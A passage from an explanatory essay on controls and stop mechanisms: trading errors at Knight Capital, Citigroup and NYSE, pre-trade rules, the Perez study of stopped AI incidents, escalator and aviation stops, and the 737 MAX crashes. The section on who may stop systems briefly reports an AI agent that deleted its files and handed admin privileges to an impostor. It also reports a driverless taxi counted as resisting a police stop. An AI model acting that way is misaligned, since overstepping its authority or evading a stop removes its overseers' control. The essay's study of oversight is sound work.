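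The table applies that rate to several ways of stopping the router. It assumes that the router traded at a steady pace, that no trades cancelled each other out, and that Knight would have lost the same 6.9 per cent of the value of its positions whatever their size.

| What stops the router | Time to stop | Exposure | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit of $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
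| An automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| An automatic limit of $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $500 million | $35 million |
| A person who cuts it off after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The $2 million limit in the first row is unrealistic for the whole firm, because a broker of Knight's size routinely needed to hold far more than that in shares. But even a $500 million limit would have prevented more than nine-tenths of the loss. The estimates for the smaller positions are probably too high, since Knight would have moved prices less when buying and selling them.

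The limit also has to count each order before the program sends it. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that ignored orders already sent but not yet completed. A limit that counts only completed trades lets the program keep sending orders until reports of those trades come back. At Knight's rate, a ten-second lag in those reports would have added about $25 million of exposure.

A cap on the size of individual orders would not have helped here, because the average trade was worth less than $2,000. Knight had a price check that stopped the router from trading more than 9.5 per cent away from the best market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Stopping many small orders requires a limit on their rate or their total, or a comparison between what enters the router and what leaves it. The comparison is the most precise, because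 a router should never trade more shares than its customers have ordered.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's error in London on 2 May 2022 was the opposite, a single enormous instruction. Two British regulators investigated it, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) largely agree. Both notices follow settlements and rely partly on the bank's own records.

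Citigroup's order-entry system had two kinds of check. Hard blocks cancelled orders that exceeded a limit, and traders could not override these blocks. Soft blocks displayed a warning that traders could dismiss.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The entry screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 shares in 13 countries.

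The screen should have made the error obvious, but a data feed was down and the system used −1 in place of the missing index price. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader, who expected to see 58 million, checked only that field and went ahead, although other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings. It showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screenfuls. Sixty-five of the warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them. A second box then correctly valued the remaining basket at about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

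The checks held back most of the basket, but in several separate steps. The FCA's figures, which do not add up exactly because of rounding, are as follows:

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
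| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, about 0.3 per cent of the basket entered but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

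The layers partly worked. The hard blocks removed more than half the value before anything reached a market, and limits on the rate of orders accounted for most of the later suspensions. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the whole day to get a good average price. Although nobody had intended it as a safety measure, it slowed the selling and gave someone time to notice.

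The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, after opening a risk screen to check a colleague's booking and seeing a large position growing in the wrong direction. The Citigroup team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

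One more hard block, on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank did not extend it to London until eleven days afterwards. It also cut the limit on each share order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. The PRA found that the bank had tested its systems one at a time and had never followed an order through all of them, a test that could have exposed gaps of this kind.

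### Why warnings fail, and what they are still for

Both regulators blamed the design of the box with 711 warnings, and a list that long does train people to dismiss it. The trader also dismissed the second box, though it was short and its figure was right. One case can't show how often people ignore a clear warning, but a designer should assume that some will, particularly just after clicking through hundreds of unclear ones.

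Hard blocks must leave room for the largest legitimate order, so they can miss smaller errors. The New York limit of $4 billion was almost 70 times the basket that the Citigroup trader intended. If the trader had typed one zero too many, the limit would have let through the resulting basket of $580 million. Hard blocks are therefore suited to orders that could never be legitimate, and soft blocks are better for those that are only unusual.

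Soft blocks work better when dismissing them takes some effort. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees American brokers, recommends that staff follow written steps before releasing an order and record their reasons, and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. This is practical only if warnings are few, so a firm has to set the thresholds to let most ordinary orders pass without one.

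### When a precondition is missing

The −1 on the Citigroup screen came from a common design error, in which a system lacks a piece of information and carries on with a made-up value. The bank's soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket failed for the same reason. Its warning, at the bottom of the list, was only that the value "cannot be found" for lack of market data, and the trader could override it like the others.

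It is safer to treat an unknown value as a failed check. If the system can't work out how large an order is, it doesn't send the order. To make this less disruptive, FINRA suggests choosing a substitute in advance, such as the previous day's closing price, to use when the usual data is missing. That price is accurate enough to catch an error of several thousandfold.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a related failure on 24 January 2023, this time at startup. The exchange normally opens each share with an auction that collects the waiting orders and sets one opening price, and continuous trading follows. That morning the auction did not take place for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities, and nobody at the exchange knew. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), another settled order, traces the failure to maintenance the evening before.

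Staff had switched on the backup trading system for the maintenance and meant to shut it down afterwards, but they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off. At about 11 p.m. an automatic health check on the backup failed because the maintenance was incomplete and the backup was still running. Staff knew about the incomplete maintenance and assumed it was the only reason. They manually marked the failed check as resolved without asking a supervisor.

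Shortly after 1 a.m. the backup connected to the industry's shared data feed and sent out empty quotes, with a price and quantity of zero, for the 2,824 securities. After a restart, the main system treated any NYSE quote in a security that day as evidence that its auction had happened, because normally there was none until the auction had run. Staff discovered that the backup was running, shut it down at 1:48 and restarted the main system, which cleared the main system's memory. But a connected system had stored the record of the empty quotes and sent it back, so the main system recorded all 2,824 auctions as complete.

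At 9:30 the system skipped the auctions in those securities and went straight to continuous trading. The first trades came from whatever orders were left, and some were at prices far from those on other markets. Trading in 84 securities was paused almost immediately. At 9:48 the exchange announced that its systems were operating normally, because its staff were checking whether each security had opened, and all of them had. Staff discovered at about 10:09 that auctions had been missed. The exchange and its members eventually undid more than 4,000 trades. NYSE paid members over $5.77 million for their losses and paid the government a $9 million penalty.

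The health check had correctly flagged a problem, and a person overruled it for a reason that was true but incomplete. NYSE now requires a second approval before anyone can mark a failed check as resolved, and it separately checks that the backup is off. More importantly, the main system now keeps its own record of which auctions have taken place. A start-up check has to work even when something is wrong, so it cannot rely on an indirect sign, such as the existence of a quote, that is reliable only while everything else is working normally.

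### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The main American law on pre-trade controls is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it applies to any broker that trades directly on an exchange or lets customers do so under its name. As the SEC sets out in the Knight order, the broker must have controls that are reasonably designed to do the following:

- stop orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit fixed in advance;
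- stop orders that are wrong in price or size, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- ensure that the broker meets its other regulatory obligations.

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight lacked almost exactly what the first two requirements call for. The rule was fully in force by the end of November 2011, eight months before the loss. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, roughly what it had lost in 70 seconds of trading, in the first case that the SEC brought under the rule.

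The rule lets each broker choose its own limits, so a firm can have every required control and still set the limits too loosely to matter. Recent findings are mostly about this problem. In December 2025 FINRA reported that some firms had set limits that were unreasonable for their business, could not document why they had chosen them, or had excluded certain types of order from the checks. Others relied on an exchange's or supplier's controls without understanding how they worked. FINRA doesn't say how many firms were involved, so its findings don't show how common these problems are.

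A small enforcement case illustrates these problems. According to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, TD Securities had no adequate system until July 2025 for documenting and reviewing the soft blocks that its traders overrode, and it agreed to pay $85,000. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, reports that a price check allowed orders up to 5 per cent away from the market, although the exchange's guideline for an obviously mistaken trade was 3 per cent. The check also did not cover orders that clients had amended electronically. Amended orders need the same check as new ones because an amendment can make a harmless order dangerous.

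After the crash that followed Citigroup's error, the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2024), announced in January 2024 a review of pre-trade controls across the EU. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had the controls but ran them differently and not always robustly. In contrast, Britain's review of August 2025, by the FCA, found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms. But those firms are probably not typical, because they trade with their own money and have a strong reason to guard it.

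ESMA followed its review with guidance for national supervisors, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps*, ESMA calls for a clear distinction between hard and soft blocks, numerical evidence for each limit, and checks on cumulative totals so that nobody can get round a limit by splitting a large order into small ones. The guidance is not binding, but Deloitte, which sells advice on complying with it, expects it to have considerable influence on how supervisors treat firms.

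### The cost of strict checks

Every check blocks some legitimate orders and delays the rest. Delay matters to firms that compete on speed, but a rule that binds every broker removes most of the advantage of skipping the check. Blocked orders are the more serious problem, and they can themselves cause losses.

According to the PRA, a Citigroup client was moving its shares from another bank in May 2018, and Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction in time, but the rest of the purchase and the entire sale missed the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which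 fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit worked as designed, but it treated two halves of one transaction as separate orders. Citigroup's systems made this worse because they did not link the two halves or list the largest problems first. The bank then had its own software check orders against each exchange's limits before sending them. A check at that point can hold or split both halves together.

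Comparing a loss of $2.7 million with losses of $48 million or $460 million makes strict checks look better than they are, because regulators publish reports on disasters but hardly anyone records the profitable trades that a limit prevented. The people who lose those profits have a reason to loosen the limits, and they often can. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on maximum value in one of the bank's systems 985 times without the required approval, or about three times every trading day.

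Some loosening of controls is reasonable. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5 per cent from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the bank raised the threshold to 15 per cent to keep the control from repeatedly interrupting ordinary trades. Nobody reviewed the threshold for more than two years, and it was still 15 per cent on 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. The FCA found that the control would have suspended more of them at 5 per cent.

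The remedy is to make every exception expire. FINRA recommends that firms require approval for a temporary increase in a limit, record the reason, and return the limit to its original value afterwards. It also recommends that they test any software that resets the limit automatically. A trader who needs a higher limit on a volatile day can still have it, but has to ask again if the need continues.

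## Who may stop the system, and why available stops go unused

Automatic checks catch only the errors that somebody foresaw. When a fault gets past them, a person has to stop the system, and that person needs a working control, the authority to use it and a reason to act. Knight Capital had no written procedure for such an incident, and its staff kept looking for the fault while the router kept trading.

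### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that stopping a system depends on rules and institutions as much as on a device. Perez divides the problem into what people can interrupt and at what risk, who may do it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The answers differ widely between settings.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
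| What can people interrupt? | The whole machine, at once | The process, but only in a set order | One train, with effects on those behind it | One part at a time, while other parts may keep running |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Drivers and controllers, after a passenger's alarm if need be | The developer, the firm using the agent and the infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
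| What evidence is enough? | A visible danger | Instrument readings beyond a fixed threshold | Signals and rules for each job | Largely the company's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | That of trained operators and officials | That of passengers and staff | Divided among developer, deploying firm and user |

An arrangement can answer three of these questions well and still fail on the fourth. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, qualified operators received high-pressure alarms but blamed a familiar problem with water in a vent pipe. A toxic chemical was causing the high pressure, and its release killed four workers.

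### What stopped 241 AI systems, and what could have stopped the rest

In his study of the AI Incident Database, Perez also recorded what had stopped each system. He set aside 80 of the 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules, and the two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the rest independently. He then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241.

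| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

Built-in cut-offs, which are closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, made up 13 per cent of the stops. Their true share is probably higher, because many successful stops are missing from the database.

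Many of the 241 stops also came too late for the first victims. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Tempe crash and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash. He does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a small child, on the ground that the harm was already over. The harm was also over in Tempe when Uber suspended testing, so it is hard to separate a stop from a late reaction.

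For the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, Perez asked whether a stop had been feasible. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop existed, but one was possible. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible, but he counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to invent the technology for it.

Of the 632 missing stops, 506 were missing for lack of legal or institutional authority and 126 for lack of technology. COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts could simply have stopped using the scores, but those that heard challenges to the program did not halt it, and no other body had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

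The overall figure hides a sharp reversal for machines that act in the world.

| Incidents with a missing stop | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy of the system** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
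| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, so the term covers driverless cars as well as software agents. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. The physical harms were also mixed, since 18 of the 51 without the technology involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. The reversal is therefore good evidence about vehicles and robots, but six incidents are too few to conclude much about software agents.

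### How solid the numbers are

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 per cent. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The reported figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement on the first question, because most incidents fall into the single category of "no stop". Kappa tends to be low in that situation even when raters mostly agree. But chance agreement on feasibility was only about 41 per cent, so the low kappa there reflects real disagreement. The total of 972 is therefore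 much more reliable than its division into 340 and 632.

Perez resolved the models' disagreements using rules he had finalized before applying them to the full set, and decided the agentic and physical cases himself. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed the coding in five. Because the sample favored harder incidents, this is not an error rate for the whole set, but it shows that two models can make the same mistake.

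The count of 506 cases of missing authority depends heavily on Perez's decision to class deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. He accepts in his coding rules that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible, and a reader who gave that obstacle more weight would move many of these cases to the other column. The physical and agentic rows would change much less, since few of the harms in them come from published content.

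The database also contains only publicly reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later, so it can't show what share of all dangerous AI systems people stop.

Perez's separate survey of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies better supports the claim that authority is missing. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to a system in operation. One of the three is the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The Act does not specify who may order a stop, or on what evidence.

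### Why pilots land when the rules require a go-around

Incident reports rarely explain why people leave an available stop unused. Researchers have studied the question more closely in aviation, where pilots can abandon a landing by adding power, climbing away and trying again, which is called a go-around. Airlines generally require a go-around when an approach is unstable below a set height, often 1,000 feet. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, off its path, sinking too quickly or not yet set up to land.

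*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews almost never follow the policy of abandoning a landing when the approach is unstable. Roughly 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 per cent of those end in a go-around. A couple of airlines said privately that their compliance was close to 100 per cent, so the low rate is not inevitable.

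The project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent event. About half had experienced both go-arounds and unstable landings, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one or the other. Those who recalled a landing had rated the danger at 2.4 on a six-point scale, while those who recalled a go-around had rated it at 4.2. Fatigue, company pressure and confidence in flying the manoeuvre barely differed between the two groups. Across the whole survey, 56 per cent of pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 per cent of those who had landed.

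Random assignment evens out differences between pilots, but not between the situations they recalled. The pilots who went around had more often faced poor visibility (19 per cent against 10) or a contaminated runway (12 per cent against 6), so some of them saw more danger because the situation was more dangerous. They were also recalling events from about three years earlier on average, and they already knew the outcome.

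Experience probably makes pilots less likely to follow the rule against landing from an unstable approach. Most pilots who continued reported a fairly normal landing, and each uneventful landing makes the rule look too cautious. Blajev and Curtis call this the "normalization of deviance", a term from research on the space shuttle disasters. Fewer than half of these pilots said that their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach. Many still regretted the decision to land.

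The pilots had reason to doubt the rule, however. They thought an aircraft should be on its path by about 800 feet, but that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500. Go-arounds are also risky. Crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits.

The benefit of compliance is uncertain too. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. In their summary, they calculate this by assuming that a go-around could have avoided the same share of all approach and landing accidents as of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. That share is 83 per cent. Runway excursions are only about a third of accidents, so on that basis the figure would be nearer 27 per cent, which would still be a very large gain from one decision.

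Blajev and Curtis's highest-rated remedy is an automatic alert for unstable approaches. It shows both pilots that the approach is unstable, so a junior pilot does not have to challenge the captain's judgement. Citigroup's box listing 711 warnings shows how easily people dismiss alerts, so this one would have to be rare and specific.

They also recommend spoken checks that a pilot must make every time, because silence is ambiguous if pilots speak only when they notice a problem. Similarly, Victorian railway crews protected a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it. A driver who ran over one and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

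Blajev and Curtis proposed that managers set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They would also let crews adjust some limits before descent, within the airline's guidelines. On a long, dry runway, for example, a crew might allow ten seconds to touch down instead of seven. The project's reviewers wanted airlines to try the new guidelines before the Foundation adopted them.

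### Two accidents on one escalator

People need no training or permission to press an escalator's stop button, but they can still fail to use it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two briefly pulled at him, but none pressed the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

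The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On 31 July a woman injured her hand when the same escalator caught her clothing, and the person ahead of her pressed the button (WHDH, *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station*, 2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

Two accidents aren't enough to show that the campaign worked. The rescuer in July was right in front of the woman, and the earlier death had been in the news. The February accident may also have been an exception. Perez cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

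In the February accident, two riders tried to pull the man free without using the stop button, which suggests that willingness to help is not enough. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach, which leaves them less to work out in an emergency.

### Giving the power to many people or to few

Letting more people stop a machine may reduce the risk of a late stop by less than expected, because passers-by do not act independently. If they did, and each of 20 passers-by had a one in ten chance of pressing the button, there would be a 12 per cent chance that nobody pressed it, compared with 20 per cent for a single attendant who responds four times out of five. In practice, someone who sees ten others walk past may conclude that nothing is wrong, or that someone has already called for help.

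Wider access also brings more wrongful stops. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. An abrupt escalator stop can throw people off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

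How widely to share the power to stop a system should therefore depend on how much harm or expense a needless stop would cause. Everyone should have that power if stopping is safe and inexpensive, but if stopping is itself dangerous, designers can let many people raise the alarm and reserve the decision for a few. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit may order one.

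Passenger alarms on modern British trains work similarly. An alarm pulled at a platform applies the brakes, while one pulled between stations alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop. This arrangement depends on the driver answering promptly. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

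Restricting who may stop a system also requires a way to check who is giving the command. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

People with the power to stop a system may still hesitate if they could lose their jobs for making a mistake. The fairest way to protect them is to judge them by what they had reason to believe at the time. American workers may refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, and London's railway byelaws punish only those who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so both rules protect people who make a reasonable mistake. But the right to refuse work protects only the worker who refuses, and the employer can keep the plant running.

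Regulators can also stop too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued another with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### What California lets officials order

Police officers and firefighters are often the ones who see the danger from a driverless car, but they have no access to its controls. In 2022 a Cruise taxi reportedly pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. Perez found only one other incident in which an AI system resisted a stop.

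On 28 April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules, which it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They give three groups different powers:

- **Police** have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026 when they see an apparent traffic violation. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).
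- **Emergency responders** can call the company, which must answer within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports. Local officials can also draw an electronic boundary around an emergency. Cars inside it must leave immediately and others must stay out, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.
- **The DMV** can suspend the permit of a company whose cars ignore such a boundary. It can also restrict where a company operates, as when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

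None of these powers is fast enough to prevent a collision. A notice comes after the violation, and a car at 25 mph travels 335 metres in 30 seconds. The call is more useful when a stationary car is blocking a fire engine. Manufacturers must also give responders instructions for handling their cars, including how to remove one from the road, and support the responders' training.

The electronic boundary is the most promising of these powers because it can keep cars away before they get in the way. It also lets officials act on what they know about the emergency without diagnosing a fault in the car. But the company still has to carry out the order, so the boundary depends on a reliable link to the fleet. A control that let officers stop a car directly would be quicker, but anyone who stole or imitated it could halt a car in fast traffic.

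## When pilot and automation fight for control: the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots have the direct control over a machine that California's emergency responders lack, and they have full authority to switch the automation off. This did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Both cockpits had a pair of switches that could have cut the software off. The Lion Air pilots never used them, and the Ethiopian pilots used them but later switched the power back on.

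### The stabilizer and the software that moved it

The small horizontal wings at the tail of an airliner are called the stabilizer. When a pilot pushes or pulls the control column, hinged panels along the stabilizer's rear edge, called elevators, raise or lower the nose. On the 737, an electric motor can also pivot the whole stabilizer. Pilots use this slower movement, called trim, so that the aircraft stays level without them having to keep pulling on the column. A stabilizer that is far out of position can overpower the elevators, however hard the pilots pull.

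Pilots can trim by running the motor with switches on the control wheel, or by turning a large wheel beside their seats by hand. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in degrees, from 0 (most nose-down) to about 17.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. A wing at too high an angle stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle rose above a threshold. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted (flaps are wing panels extended for take-off and landing). Boeing designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low ones. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019), which credits The Seattle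 Times, reports that the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, a small vane that turns with the airflow. MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

### Why MCAS acted again after each correction

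Pressing the trim switch stopped MCAS at once, but five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS acted again if the sensor still gave a high reading. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air 610 by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), this design was based on the assumption that pilots would trim until the aircraft was fully back in balance, so that each new activation would start from a safe position.

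MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, a rate given in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). A full movement of 2.5 degrees therefore took just over nine seconds. The pilots' switches were slower, because the motor normally runs at a lower speed when the flaps are up and only MCAS was exempt. The positions recorded on the Lion Air flight suggest about 0.2 degrees per second. To undo one full activation, a pilot had to hold the switch for about 12.5 seconds:

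**net nose-down movement per cycle = 2.5 − (0.2 × seconds of trim)**

The table starts with the stabilizer at 5 degrees and supposes that every activation runs to its full 2.5 degrees.

| Pilot holds the switch each time for | Net movement per cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 seconds | None | The stabilizer returns to 5 degrees, and the cycle repeats every 27 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 1.3 degrees | The stabilizer reaches its nose-down limit in about 49 seconds |
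| 2 seconds | 2.1 degrees | The stabilizer reaches its nose-down limit in about 35 seconds |
| Not at all | 2.5 degrees, once | The stabilizer stays at 2.5 degrees |

Real activations varied with speed and the sensor reading, and pilots often cut them short. As the last row shows, a series of brief corrections could leave the aircraft worse off than no correction, because MCAS repeated itself only after a pilot had used the trim switch. Boeing had limited each activation but not their total. A cap on individual orders would have left the same gap at Knight Capital.

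### Lion Air 610

Mechanics had replaced the aircraft's left sensor the day before the crash, after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement, a used part overhauled in Florida, read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer who installed it did not record the test readings, and later gave investigators photographs of a test on a different aircraft.

As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker started. This motor shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and it ran for most of the flight. Within 40 seconds the first officer had also called out warnings that the two airspeed readings disagreed, as did the two altitude readings. The pilots got no warning of the underlying problem, which was that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant that warning to be standard, but its display software showed it only to airlines that had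 chosen an optional indicator, about one in five. Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down from 6.1 to 3.8 degrees over ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS off for more than two minutes. The pilots probably did not know why the trouble had eased. They retracted the flaps again, and the voice recorder picked up no discussion of doing so.

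MCAS then acted 26 times in six and a half minutes. The captain countered the first 21 activations. By KNKT's timings, MCAS ran for about 96 seconds in all and the crew trimmed for about 125, roughly the ratio needed to cancel its effect, because the crew's trim moved the stabilizer more slowly. Meanwhile, the first officer spent nearly four minutes looking for the checklist on unreliable airspeed and then read it aloud. This was a reasonable response to the alerts, but the checklist did not address the stabilizer's movement.

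The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The table shows the stabilizer's movement from 5.4 degrees to almost the end of its travel.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS ran for | Stabilizer position after MCAS | First officer then trimmed for | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 3.4° | 1 s | Not given |
| 39 | 3 s | 2.9° | 5 s | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 27 | 8 s | 1.3° | 2 s | 82 lb (37 kg) |
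| 11 | 4 s | 0.3° | 2 s | 93 lb (42 kg) |

The first officer trimmed nose-up for ten seconds, against 23 seconds of nose-down trim from MCAS. Twice he told the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain replied that it was okay.

### The crew that cut it off

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the evening before with the same faulty sensor and a different crew. The NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, describes the flight. The stick shaker ran throughout, the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew countered it with the trim switches, then noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's motor. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost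 immediately, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

Switching the motor back on was risky, but it confirmed the diagnosis. The captain later reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light for the pressures that set the feel of the control column, but not the runaway trim. Engineers flushed an air-pressure line, cleaned a connector, ran tests that found nothing wrong, and released the aircraft. The next crew had to diagnose the problem again without being told what the previous crew had found.

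### Ethiopian 302

Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The stick shaker started. The captain got the autopilot to engage on the third attempt, but it disconnected itself after 32 seconds. MCAS acted as soon as the flaps were up.

| Time after MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
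| 0 s | MCAS runs for nine seconds | 4.6° to 2.1° |
| 14 s | The captain trims for two seconds | 2.3° |
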